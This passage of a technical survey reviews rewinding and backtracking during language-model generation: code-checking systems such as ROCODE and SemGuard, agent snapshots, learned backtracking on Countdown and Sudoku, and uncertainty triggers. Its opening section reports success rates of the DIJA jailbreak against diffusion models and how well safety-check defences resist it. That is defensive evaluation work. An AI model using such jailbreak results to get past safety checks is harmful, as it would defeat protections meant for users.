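| DIJA | 85.5% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 36.0% |

The defence helped LLaDA much more than Dream, for which a simple safety reminder worked slightly better on average. An earlier defence, *DiffuGuard* (2025), also checks and repairs blocks. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it lowered LLaDA's average from 41.4% to 33.5% but raised Dream's from 18.5% to 42.2%, and most of the responses Dream produced with it contained broken text.

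Masking only the draft did little to stop DIJA. When Lee and colleagues left the prompt intact, the attack still succeeded against LLaDA 82.0% of the time, probably because the harmful prompt led the model back to a similar answer. In another test, raising the masked share of the prompt from 60% to 100% cut DIJA's success rate from 77.9% to 26.5%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%, but the other answers may not have been useful, because a model that has lost most of the prompt can answer a different question without refusing.

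Early checks worked better than late ones. The DIJA attack succeeded 59.3% of the time when the check came a quarter of the way through the response, and 76% when it came at the end. Checking LLaDA after every block instead of only the first lowered the attack's success rate from 59.3% to 52.6%, but raised the extra computation from 19.5% to 39.4%. Lee and colleagues consider one check sufficient, although it cannot detect harm that begins in a later block.

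## Writing code: going back when a partial program fails a check

A safety guard has to predict where an unfinished answer is heading, but software can check unfinished code more directly. A parser can check the grammar of a half-written program, and the computer can run the lines written so far on a sample input. Botta and colleagues trained a verifier for their Python test cases, but these checks need no training. When one fails, the error message often gives a line number where the software can start looking for the problem.

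An unfinished program usually looks broken even if every line is right, so the software has to close the open parts before it can check the program. The line number marks where the program failed, which may be well after the line that caused the failure.

### ROCODE

In *ROCODE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe is the first system to rewind code while a model is writing it. After each statement the model writes, a compiler checks the program so far, and the software runs it on sample inputs if any are available. A long run of statements of the same type also counts as an error, because models sometimes get stuck writing one "print" or "elif" after another. Once the program is complete, the software runs any public tests, which pair sample inputs with the expected outputs.

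After a failed check, the software first returns to the reported position. If the same error comes back, or the report has no line number, it returns to the start of the statement containing the token the model was least certain about. To discourage a repeat, it multiplies the probability of each token on the failed path by 0.9ᵏ, where k is the token's distance from the point of return. The first token keeps its full probability and the token ten places later keeps 35%, so the penalty is heaviest near the place where the error appeared.

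The main test used CodeLlama 7B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. The last three methods in the table had the same limit of 1,024 tokens per task.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens used | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 31.1% | 446 | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, filtered by public tests | 36.0% | 532 | 0.33 |
| Repair of the finished program | 32.5% | 623 | 0.50 |
| ROCODE | 57.3% | 503 | 0.62 |

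ROCODE used fewer tokens than filtering but took almost twice as long, mainly because of the repeated compiler checks.

Most of its lead over filtering came from abandoning bad attempts early and discouraging repeats, rather than from keeping part of the draft. A variant that detected errors and applied penalties as usual, but always went back to the beginning, solved 50.6% of the tasks. That accounts for about 15 of the 21 points, and keeping the good lines added about 7. Keeping good work mattered far more than early detection in the theoretical chain of ten steps, but HumanEval functions are short, so a restart throws away little.

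### One function, step by step

Wu, Li and colleagues build on ROCODE in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*. After the model finishes a line, their software turns the fragment into something Python can run. For example, it completes unfinished indented blocks and adds a temporary "break" to an open "while" loop so that the trial run ends. It then checks the syntax, runs the public tests and looks for repetition. If the fragment passes, the new line joins the accepted text. If it fails, the software goes back to the line where the failure was reported. On the third failure in a row at the same place, it goes back to the most uncertain statement so far instead.

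One HumanEval task asks for the average distance of a list of numbers from their mean. In an example from the paper, the first line of the attempt stores the average of the list in a variable called `mean`. The second line is:

```python
return sum(abs(x - mean(numbers)) for x in numbers)
```

For the input [1, 2, 3, 4], the first line sets `mean` to 2.5 and passes. The second line tries to use `mean` as a function, although it is now a number, and Python stops with an error there. The software keeps the first line and deletes the second, and the model goes on to write:

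```python
return sum(abs(x - mean) for x in numbers)
```

This line runs, but as printed in the paper it is still wrong. It never divides by the number of values, so it returns the total distance, 4, instead of the average, 1. A public test with an expected output would catch the mistake, but no line of the function has crashed, so the software has no line number to go back to and must rely on the model's uncertainty to choose where to go back.

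In a diagnostic run with CodeLlama 7B on HumanEval, 58% of the rewinds followed a program that ran but gave a wrong answer. Uncertainty determined the destination in 71% of all rewinds, so in practice it was much more than a fallback.

### Why a rewind can repeat itself

The main experiments used greedy decoding, so rewinding alone would reproduce the deleted line. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply the weight of the first deleted token by 0.9 at each rewind. This makes a repeat less likely without ruling it out, which matters because the token itself may be fine.

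One such penalty is often too weak to change a greedy choice. Suppose the model gives "return" a probability of 0.6 and the next most likely token 0.3. After one rewind, "return" has a weight of 0.54 and is still chosen. Its weight falls below 0.3 after seven rewinds. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.01, changing the choice would take 44 rewinds.

This may be why going back only to reported lines took an average of 72 rewinds per HumanEval task in a test described below, compared with 13 when the software could also go back to uncertain statements. Where the model is uncertain, the alternatives are closer in probability, so a small penalty can change which one it chooses. But the penalty applies to the first token of the statement, and the uncertain token may come later.

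### Two measures of uncertainty

The entropy of a next-token distribution is

H = −Σ p · ln p

where the sum runs over all the tokens the model could write next. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one token has 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, it is only 0.17.

Negative log-likelihood, −ln p, depends only on the probability p of the token the model wrote. It is 0.69 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.03 for one with 0.97. It differs from entropy when the remaining probability is spread over many tokens. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the negative log-likelihood is still 0.69, but the entropy rises to 2.65.

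Wu and colleagues scored each statement by either the highest entropy of any token in it or the average negative log-likelihood of its tokens. They also tried six other signals, two of which run the model five times per token with parts of the network randomly switched off. The highest entropy and the average negative log-likelihood did best overall, but no signal was best in every test. On HumanEval, CodeLlama 7B solved 39% of the tasks with the highest-entropy signal and 44% with the gap between the two most probable tokens. The two signals that require five runs per token did worst, at 36% and 37%.

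### Gains over starting again

The study covers seven open models, six with about 7 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Five benchmarks test whether the code works, usually by pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's single submitted program passes every hidden test. A sixth, Dsec-Python, measures how closely a security patch matches the intended edit, without trying to exploit the patched code.

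The comparison method restarts from the original prompt whenever an attempt fails. Both methods may generate up to 1,536 tokens per task, including discarded ones. The gains are in percentage points across the seven models.

| Benchmark | Score with restarts | Median gain from rewinding | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | 20–48% | 18 | 13–20 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 14–34% | 10 | 9–13 |
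| HumanEval in C++ | 15–43% | 14 | 10–26 |
| CodeForces (competition problems) | 3–11% | 4 | 2–4 |
| APPS (competition problems) | 5–16% | 3 | 1–7 |
| Dsec-Python (security patches) | 45–52% | 5 | 3–6 |

The largest gain, 26 points, came from Qwen2.5 7B on the C++ tasks, where its score rose from 17% to 43%. The median gain over all 35 combinations of model and code benchmark was 10 points. Rewinding helped much less on competition problems, which need longer programs and harder reasoning.

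These gains probably overstate the advantage over restarting. A model that decodes greedily from the same prompt should write the same program every time, so restarting uses up the budget without producing a new program. CodeLlama 7B solved 23% of HumanEval with restarts, the same share as with one attempt.

Wu and colleagues also ran a fairer test on CodeLlama 7B, with a temperature of 0.2 to add some randomness. All three strategies stopped when the program passed the public tests.

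| Strategy | HumanEval solved | Average tokens | CodeForces solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 23.2% | 1,224 | 2.2% | 1,427 |
| Return to the reported line | 32.3% | 935 | 2.2% | 1,399 |
| Reported line, then uncertain statement | 41.5% | 644 | 4.4% | 1,305 |

On HumanEval, the full method solved 18 percentage points more problems than restarting did, using about half the tokens. On CodeForces, it solved four of 90 problems, and restarting solved two. Even at a temperature of 0.2, successive attempts tend to be similar, which again puts restarting at a disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues sampled more freely from the same model, and several attempts filtered by public tests solved 36.0% of HumanEval, compared with 26.7% for one attempt. Wu and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so small differences in their results mean little.

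### Which part does the work

To separate the parts of the method, Wu and colleagues switched them on and off for CodeLlama 7B on HumanEval.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 23% |
| Checks without rewinding | 25% |
| Rewinding guided only by uncertainty | 27% |
| Rewinding guided by error reports | 33% |
| Full method without the 0.9 penalty | 37% |
| Full method | 39% |

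Rewinding guided by error reports accounts for 10 of the 16 points, and adding uncertainty accounts for the other 6. Uncertainty on its own is a poor guide, presumably because it can be high when there are two correct ways to write something.

Rewinding without the penalty scored 14 points higher than a single attempt, which is puzzling because greedy decoding should reproduce the deleted text exactly. The paper gives a default temperature of zero and no other value for this test. Some randomness must have entered the process, or the software must have varied the attempts in another way.

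It is also unclear how much the uncertainty signal contributes. Using any of the eight signals raised the solve rate above the 33% reached with error reports alone. The signals may all be good at finding the fault, or it may help to go back further after repeated failures, as it did with Botta and colleagues' brackets. Comparing the signals with returning to a random earlier statement would separate the two explanations.

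The diagnostic run only weakly supports the first one. On HumanEval, when uncertainty was used to choose the line to go back to and the error report also gave a usable line, the two lines were within three lines of each other in 86% of cases. But these functions are short, so most lines are near each other, and a line close to the reported one may not be close to the cause.

### What the public tests contribute

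Both systems use public tests while the model writes, and the final score comes from hidden tests. Comparing them with one ordinary attempt is unfair because the ordinary model gets no feedback. A fairer baseline is to restart until a program passes the same public tests.

Expected outputs may account for much of ROCODE's gain. On MBPP, Jiang and colleagues gave the software a sample input but no expected output. With greedy decoding, ROCODE raised the share of MBPP tasks solved by 5 points, from 35.5% to 40.5%. On HumanEval, where expected outputs were available, the gain was 23 points, from 31.1% to 53.8%. The share of programs that compiled rose by about 16 points on both. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with sample inputs revealing crashes and only expected outputs revealing wrong answers.

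Public tests also miss many wrong programs. In the equal-budget test on HumanEval, 110 of 164 programs ran but failed a final test when the model went back only to reported lines. The full method reduced this to 76 but solved only 15 more tasks, so about 19 more programs must have failed in some other way, such as crashing.

### Faults that surface late

A wrong formula on line 3 may cause no visible failure until line 10, and rewinding only to line 10 then keeps the mistake. A rewind can also go too far. *SemGuard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) follows ROCODE through a task that asks for the fewest brackets needed to balance a string. On the last rewind, the fault was on line 10 but the highest entropy was on line 3, so ROCODE deleted correct code along with the mistake, and the program still failed.

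They then examined ROCODE's rewinds on 30 tasks from each of three datasets. On average, more than half of the rewinds rejected code that could still have led to a correct program. Not all of these rewinds were wasted, since the model may have been unlikely to find a correct continuation.

SemGuard replaces the tests with a trained verifier. The researchers collected pairs of nearly identical programs, one correct and one wrong, and marked the line where the error begins. They used these pairs to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model to score a draft after every line. If the score is 0.5 or lower, the software deletes only the latest line, lowers the probability of its first token and lets the code-writing model try again. After three tries, the software keeps the version with the best score.

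On 120 competition-style problems with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, SemGuard solved 38.1% and ROCODE 35.8%, a difference of fewer than three problems. But SemGuard needed no tests and took 13 seconds per task, compared with ROCODE's 32.5. ROCODE beat filtering by only 2.5 points on these problems, far less than in its original evaluation. SemGuard needs a good verifier. With a smaller one of 770 million parameters, it solved 28.3%, less than the 30.3% that ordinary sampling solved.

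In stricter programming languages, a compiler can find more faults without running the program. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) close an unfinished Rust program with placeholders so that the ordinary compiler can check it. They prove, for a small Rust-like language, that this check never rejects a fragment that could still become a valid program. After an error, the model tries again with the rejected fragment and the compiler's message in its prompt, so this is an informed restart rather than a strict rewind.

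When the researchers replayed 961 faulty files, the software raised the alarm a median of 3 lines after the place the compiler would eventually report. The mean was 27.7 lines because a few alarms came very late. Of the latest quarter of alarms, about 90% involved missing names, functions or methods. The software can't treat a missing function as an error while the model might still define it further down.

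Across seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, 66% of programs failed to compile when the models received no feedback. Feedback on finished programs lowered this to 21%, and adding the early checks lowered it to 13%. The share of programs that passed their tests improved less, from an average of about 60% to 63%.

### Coding agents

Coding agents write code over many steps, using tools to edit files and run commands. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) checks each edit while the agent is writing it. For every error, its compiler identifies the last point from which a different continuation could still avoid the error. That point may not be on the reported line. For example, the error message for an unused variable points to its definition, but the model can still fix the problem by using the variable later. For each possible restart point, the software estimates how many tokens a restart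 would use and how likely it is to succeed. If no restart is worth the tokens, the software passes the error to the agent.

With Nemotron 3 30B, an open model from Nvidia, Trellis raised the share of files that compiled from 84.4% to 94.9%. The share of tasks fully solved rose only from 11.2% to 12.6%, which could be due to chance. In a separate test, where the agent got compiler feedback with or without rewinding, rewinding raised the share of files that compiled from 73.9% to 81.8%, but the share of tasks solved went from 12.5% to 11.7%. These tasks are evidently hard mostly for reasons other than compiler errors.

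An agent also changes the machine it works on by installing packages, starting services and filling databases. Deleting tokens does not undo these changes. *HerAgent* (2026) describes an agent that sets up software environments and saves a checkpoint after each successful block of commands. When a block fails, the agent first tries to repair it, and restores an earlier checkpoint only if the evidence suggests a fault in an earlier block.

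*Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) tested whether restoring a saved machine works better than starting fresh. After a failed attempt, the system restored a promising snapshot and started a new agent from it. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran each of five tasks five times per method, with a million tokens per run. It succeeded in 17 of 25 runs with fresh retries and 6 of 25 with snapshots. Graviet works for Daytona, whose snapshots the study used, so the company did not stand to gain from this result.

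The researchers give several reasons. The first attempt used up part of the budget, and the snapshots often contained plausible mistakes that the next agent built on. File edits and successful commands were also poor signs of progress. The new agent received the files without the previous agent's understanding of them. One restored agent used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. A token-level rewind avoids the loss of understanding because the model still has everything it wrote before the rewind point in its context.

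Snapshots did help when the progress was hard to recreate. In a task the researchers built around a database outside the code folder, agents that started from a full snapshot succeeded in 4 of 5 runs. Agents that started from scratch or with only the saved code changes failed all 5.

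## Puzzles and mathematics: learned backtracking in reasoning

A coding system can run part of a program to check whether it works. Unfinished reasoning can rarely be tested this way, so researchers have tried to train models to detect failed lines of reasoning themselves. Most of these models use written backtracking, which leaves the failed attempt in the context. A few systems use a true rewind, in which software deletes the failed step. The two methods differ in how much computation they use and in what the model can see when it tries again.

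### Search written out as text

Much of this research uses Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target can vary. In an example from *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025), the player must make 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22, using each number once. A depth-first search follows one path to its end before it tries another. It begins with 96 − 78 = 18 and 22 − 11 = 11. The remaining numbers, 18 and 11, give 7 or 29, and neither is 16. The search goes back one step, keeps the 18 and tries 18 − 11 = 7, which leaves 22 and 7. These give 15 or 29, so it goes back again and tries 22 / 11 = 2, which leads to the solution, 18 − 2 = 16.

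With four numbers, there are 6 pairs and 4 operations to choose from in the first step, 3 pairs and 4 operations in the second, and 1 pair and 4 operations in the last, which gives 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths.

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote out whole searches like this one as text, including the dead ends. They trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 of these searches, produced by 12 search strategies. Only 57% reached the target. A second model learned from 500,000 correct solutions with no dead ends. On new puzzles, the model trained on searches solved 51.3%, compared with 25.7% for the second model.

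The comparison did not give both models the same amount of computation. The search model could fill a 4,096-token context with attempts, while the other model wrote a single three-step solution. Even so, the experiment showed that a model can learn to search from imperfect examples. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the search models solved 36% of the previously unsolved puzzles, including some that none of the original strategies could solve.

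Written searches quickly become long. Gandhi and colleagues limited their puzzles to four numbers because a search with five can take 60,000 tokens. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that a model cannot learn from a search that exceeds its context length, so Stream of Search relied on shortcuts that made the searches shorter but less successful. Deleting failed branches would save space in the context.

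### Deleting the failed step

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, trained models to request such a deletion. Half of their training examples are correct solutions. The other half consist of a correct beginning, one wrong step and a backtrack token. For a puzzle x, training minimises the average of

−log P(solution | x) − log P(beginning | x) − log P(backtrack | x, beginning, wrong step)

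As in the training for the reset token, the training objective has no term that rewards the model for writing the wrong step. Two fifths of the wrong steps contain an arithmetic error, and two fifths use a number that is not available. Only one fifth are legal moves that lead away from the solution, which are the hardest wrong steps to recognise.

To solve a puzzle without an outside checker, the model samples N continuations. Those without a backtrack token become candidate answers. From those with the token, the software picks √N, deletes the last step of each and lets the model continue from there. It repeats this for b rounds and returns the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability per token.

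The table shows the share of puzzles solved by two sizes of Llama 3.2.

| Method | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct solutions, one greedy attempt | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Best of 8, chosen by a reward model | 41.3% | 47.8% |
| Best of 32, chosen by a reward model | 25.6% | 44.4% |
| Trained to backtrack, one greedy attempt | 28.9% | 27.6% |
| Trained to backtrack, 32 samples, no rewinds | 70.7% | 60.2% |
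| Trained to backtrack, 32 samples, one round of rewinds | 73.5% | 64.1% |

The 1B model gained 45 percentage points over ordinary training, but only about three of them came from rewinding. Most of the gain came from sampling many continuations and choosing well among them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the backtrack token replaces a reward model here, since a continuation that contains it probably went wrong. More rounds of rewinding added little because the model's later attempts became too similar.

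The evaluation does not test the ordinary model with 32 attempts and an exact check of each answer, which would have been a useful comparison and takes only a few lines of code to check in Countdown. The reward model was evidently a poor substitute for an exact check, because the 1B model did worse with 32 candidates than with 8.

Yang and colleagues also found, oddly, that the larger model missed the target more often than the smaller one, although its arithmetic was more accurate. They trained the larger model at a lower numerical precision, so size may not be the only cause.

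In a further experiment, the models were trained on the correct solutions their own searches had found. After three rounds of this training, the 1B model solved more puzzles in one greedy attempt than it did with the full search. For this puzzle, at least, rewinding was more useful for producing training data than for answering.

### One long search or many short attempts

Qin and colleagues tested a question that Stream of Search had left open, whether a fixed amount of computation is better spent on one long written search or on many independent answers. They also added a second puzzle, Sudoku, in which the player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and each of the nine 3 × 3 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9.

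In one of their examples, the top row begins as 7 _ 2 4 _ _ _ _ 5. The solver fills the cells it can deduce, then has to guess. It puts 1 in the second cell, 3 in the fifth and 6 in the seventh. These guesses determine more than 30 other cells before the solver reaches one that no digit fits. It changes the seventh cell to 8 and gets stuck again. It then goes back to the fifth cell and changes the 3 to a 9, which leads to a solution with 6 in the seventh cell after all. The error was in an earlier guess, and the solver discovered it long after making it.

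For each type of puzzle, the researchers trained two small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. The backtracking model learned from complete depth-first searches, while the direct model learned only from the correct path. At test time, the direct model wrote many independent answers, and software checked them. A puzzle counted as solved if any answer was right.

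The researchers matched the long search and the separate answers by arithmetic operations rather than tokens. This matters because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so later tokens in a long search take more computation. By their formula for the Countdown model, a search of 4,096 tokens takes as much computation as 23 separate answers of 256 tokens, even though 16 such answers contain the same number of tokens.

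At every budget, the direct model solved more of the 200 test puzzles on Countdown, and the backtracking model solved more on Sudoku. On both games, the backtracking model gained less and less as its searches grew longer.

Qin and colleagues give two reasons for the poor result on Countdown. One is that the model copied an inefficient search. It tended to make many mistakes on the puzzles where the depth-first search had made many, while the direct model usually found a solution within ten attempts. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but not enough to outperform the direct model.

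The other reason is that the model wrote out steps it could have worked out silently. When the researchers left the last step of each branch out of the training searches, the new model solved 124 of 200 puzzles, up from 102 and about as many as the direct model. However, it failed on 19 puzzles that the old model had solved.

### Why Sudoku was different

The researchers attribute the difference between the puzzles mainly to depth. A Countdown solution has three steps, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. To test this, they made a deeper Countdown with eight numbers, in which the first four must make the fifth and the last four must make the target. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model did better. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. This reduced the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, but there was no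 clear trend at 17 million.

This agrees with the chain that Azarmehr and colleagues studied. If each step succeeds half the time and every failure means starting over, a three-step chain takes eight runs on average, but a 50-step chain takes about 10¹⁵.

But the backtracking Countdown model also learned from worse search traces, because the depth-first search that produced them solved only 57% of the Countdown puzzles, compared with about 98% of the Sudokus. Increasing model size from 3 million to 144 million parameters improved both Sudoku models and the direct Countdown model, but not the backtracking Countdown model, which was already close to the limit set by its training examples.

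The direct model's win on Countdown also depends on a perfect checker for finished answers. When the researchers instead picked the model's most frequent answer, the result was little better than a single attempt. On problems with no easy way to check answers, much of the advantage of sampling many of them could disappear.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that favours responses with above-average rewards. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the puzzles were the same as before.

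The backtracking model improved at every budget. With 4,096 tokens, it solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, up from 51%. The depth-first search it had originally copied solved 57%. The model's mistakes also matched the search's less closely, which suggests that it had found better strategies.

After reinforcement learning, the direct model solved 82 of the 200 puzzles on its first attempt, many more than before. These were puzzles it could already solve within 64 attempts. But its answers became so similar that further attempts added little. The training had taught it to give its best answer immediately, which reduced the variety that best-of-N relies on.

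After this training, the backtracking model did about as well as the direct model had before reinforcement learning. The training therefore removed the disadvantage of written backtracking on Countdown but did not give it a clear lead. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on Sudoku, and their models are tiny and trained on a single puzzle, so the results may not carry over to large reasoning models.

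### Do failed branches affect the next decision?

Qin and colleagues' models don't rewind in the strict sense, because every failed branch stays in the context. The researchers suspect that a model has trouble keeping track of a long search. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) isolates one part of this problem, the decision to continue or go back.

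Two searches that reach the same partial solution by different routes have the same ways forward, so the right decision depends only on the current state of the search. Phua and colleagues tested whether a trained model's decisions also depend only on that state, mainly using a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver must set each of 50 variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Conventional software worked out the consequences of each choice and marked any contradiction. The model, which had about 6 million parameters, had to make the choices and go back when one was marked as leading to a contradiction.

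The researchers trained two versions on the same 5,000 search records. One used ordinary attention and could attend to every earlier decision, while the other used a mask so that it could attend only to the puzzle and the current state. They compared 28,420 pairs of cases with the same current state but different histories. The ordinary model chose the same action for both cases in 71% of pairs, and the masked model did so in all of them.

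The table shows how many puzzles the models solved.

| Training | Tested with full history | Tested with current state only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, full histories | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Masked attention, full histories | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary attention, 100,000 separate states | – | 93.0% |

Deleting the history did not rescue the model that had learned with it. It did even worse, because it had come to rely on that history. Models that learned to decide from the current state alone solved over 90%, whether a mask or the training data enforced this. (The masked model's low score with the full history has a different cause, according to Phua and colleagues. The text grew longer than anything in training, so the model met unfamiliar token positions.)

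This complicates the case for rewinding a model that has learned from written searches, because removing its failed attempts may also remove cues it depends on. Phua and colleagues suggest that clearing the context could help large language models that search through their own reasoning, but have not tested this. Their experiments also used conventional software to detect every contradiction, and no tool can do that for ordinary arguments in words.

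The current state in these tests includes a list of the options already tried, so removing the failed branches doesn't remove the record of what failed. The position of the list also matters. In a simpler test, a model had to visit every branch of a tree, and the record of visited branches was scattered through its earlier text. Accuracy fell exponentially with the number of branches. A model that recalls each branch correctly 99% of the time would recall 64 branches without error only 53% of the time. Writing the list next to the current decision solved the problem. A rewinding system may therefore work best if it deletes the failed text and keeps a short note of what it tried.

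### The small return from a second rewind

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GCoT-Decoding*, used true rewinds for general question answering, with an untrained trigger. The model starts up to ten answers with different first tokens and completes each greedily. In each answer, the software looks for the first token, from the third onward, with a probability below 0.2. It goes back to the token before that one, tries two alternatives there, and completes each. It then groups answers with similar meanings and returns one from the group with the highest total confidence.

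In one example, the question is what position the American footballer Von Miller plays. The model first answers "defensive end", with a dip at the word "plays". Rewinding to just before that word leads to the correct answer, "outside linebacker". Rewinding to a later point, after the model has committed to the wrong phrase, does not help.

On SQuAD, a reading test, Gemma 7B answered 52.7% of questions correctly without rewinds and 54.6% with them. The trigger fired on 28% of questions, and Luo and colleagues report that rewinding corrected the answer in 36.5% of those cases, or about 10% of all questions. This is far more than the net gain of 1.9 points. The other starting points may already have produced the right answer to many of these questions, or the rewinds may have made some right answers wrong. Rewinding to random or late positions lowered the score slightly, so the choice of position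 mattered. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, rewinding added 1.0 point for Gemma 7B and 1.5 points for Mistral 7B.

The researchers also varied the number of rewinds allowed per answer. A second rewind improved the results slightly, a third made no real difference, and a fourth and fifth made them worse. The total number of answers was fixed, so each extra rewind used up an attempt that could have gone to a different start. In Botta and colleagues' bracket test, by contrast, four rewinds worked much better than one. That system had a verifier trained to recognise errors, and its extra rewinds did not displace other attempts. A dip in probability is weaker evidence of an error than the verifier's judgement, as the results on code also suggested.

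### Signs of doubt inside the model

A better trigger might come from the model's internal activations. *The Value Axis*, which counted phrases such as "Wait" in Qwen3-8B's mathematics, also studied the model's activations just before those phrases. The researchers set up conversations about guessing a hidden rule and compared the activations before and after the text satisfied the rule. The difference defines a direction, and the position of other activations along it serves as a score for how well the model's current approach seems to be going.

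On AIME problems, this score dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Pushing the activations towards a low score made the model backtrack more often, and pushing them towards a high score made it backtrack less. The direction therefore causally influences backtracking.

To work as a rewind trigger, however, the score would have to reveal mistakes, and it mainly follows the model's confidence. It was usually higher for correct code than for the same code with a bug, but the difference was less clear than between correct code and code with its lines shuffled. When the researchers trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", the score also rose where that word appeared. Models told to use their preferred word in variable names wrote fewer comments in their code, as if they were more confident in it.

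The researchers did not use the score to trigger rewinds. A drop just before "Wait" marks a problem the model was about to address anyway. The score would be more useful as a trigger if it also dropped at mistakes the model leaves uncorrected, but the backtracking experiments did not measure whether it does.

Some models can revise an answer before writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it chooses a token. Researchers can read off its preferred answer after every pass. When asked how starfish are classified, the model first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm".

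Cui and Ye gave it 260 four-choice questions and 30 passes for each. They counted a reversal if one answer led for at least three passes, but another later led for at least three and became the final answer. Reversals happened in 32% of cases, and the model was 34% more accurate in those cases than in the rest. Since 52% of reversals ended at the correct answer, the 34% is probably a relative difference, which would put accuracy in the other cases at about 39%.

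Cui and Ye conclude that revising makes the model more accurate, but their evidence is a correlation, and reversals may be more common on questions the model can answer. Almost half of the reversals ended at a wrong answer, so a reversal is not a reliable sign that the model has corrected itself. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests that the early passes rely on superficial similarity. These reversals happen before the model has written anything, so there is no text to delete. They could make some rewinds unnecessary, but they do not help detect errors already in the text.

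### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest trigger would be to ask the model for its confidence after every step. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems with four models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step, the model gave its confidence, as a percentage, in that step and in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in 2,017 solutions.

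At the first error, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of errors for Llama and at no more than 1.6% for the other models. Theron also compared faulty and sound steps at the same position in a solution. The faulty step had the lower confidence between 50% and 56% of the time, counting ties as half, so these confidence scores are nearly useless as a trigger.

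The models did respond to doubt from outside. Theron replaced the percentages after a step with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached the right answer.

| Model | After a faulty step, 95% → 10% | After a sound step, 95% → 10% | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56% |
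| Mistral 7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14.7B | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 45% |

The last column gives the share of alarms that must be correct for the intervention to help on balance. If doubt adds g points after a faulty step and subtracts h points after a sound one, this share is h / (g + h). For Llama, it is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. An instruction to re-examine earlier steps when confidence was low raised Phi-4's correction rate to 38.5%. But it also made false alarms more harmful for Llama, which then reached the right answer after 53.4% of sound steps at low confidence, compared with 76.2% at high confidence.

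These results do not rule out better internal triggers. Theron suggests that the models may register uncertainty without expressing it in the percentage, which would fit the findings on the value axis. The study did not test token probabilities or models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1.

It also did not test deletion. The faulty step stayed in the context, followed by a low number, so the break-even figures apply to written backtracking. A true rewind would remove both the step and the number. A false alarm would then waste the tokens in one good step and risk replacing it with a worse one, but it would not lead the model to treat correct work still in its context as wrong.

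## Revising a finished answer instead of rewinding

Theron's models rarely detected a wrong step when asked about it immediately. Post-hoc revision checks the answer only once it is complete. The critic therefore has more information than a process verifier, but the model has already generated the whole answer, and the mistake is usually still in its context when it tries again.

### Draft, critique, rewrite

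*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the version of the loop that later studies usually test against. One model writes a draft, gives feedback that names something to change and how to change it, and writes a new version, with a separate prompt for each step. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The loop ends after four rounds, or sooner if the model finds nothing more to change. In one example, the draft was a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. In its feedback, the model called this slow and suggested the formula n(n + 1)/2, and it then rewrote the function in one line.

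With GPT-4, revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with first drafts, and revision raised the share of programs the model sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%. Accuracy on mathematics problems barely changed, rising from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critic was weak there, and ChatGPT's feedback on its mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When outside feedback identified wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points.

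### When nobody tells the model it is wrong

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction without outside feedback. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. They also ran a version that used the reference answers to stop as soon as the model was right, as some earlier studies had done.

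| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds | Stopping once right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
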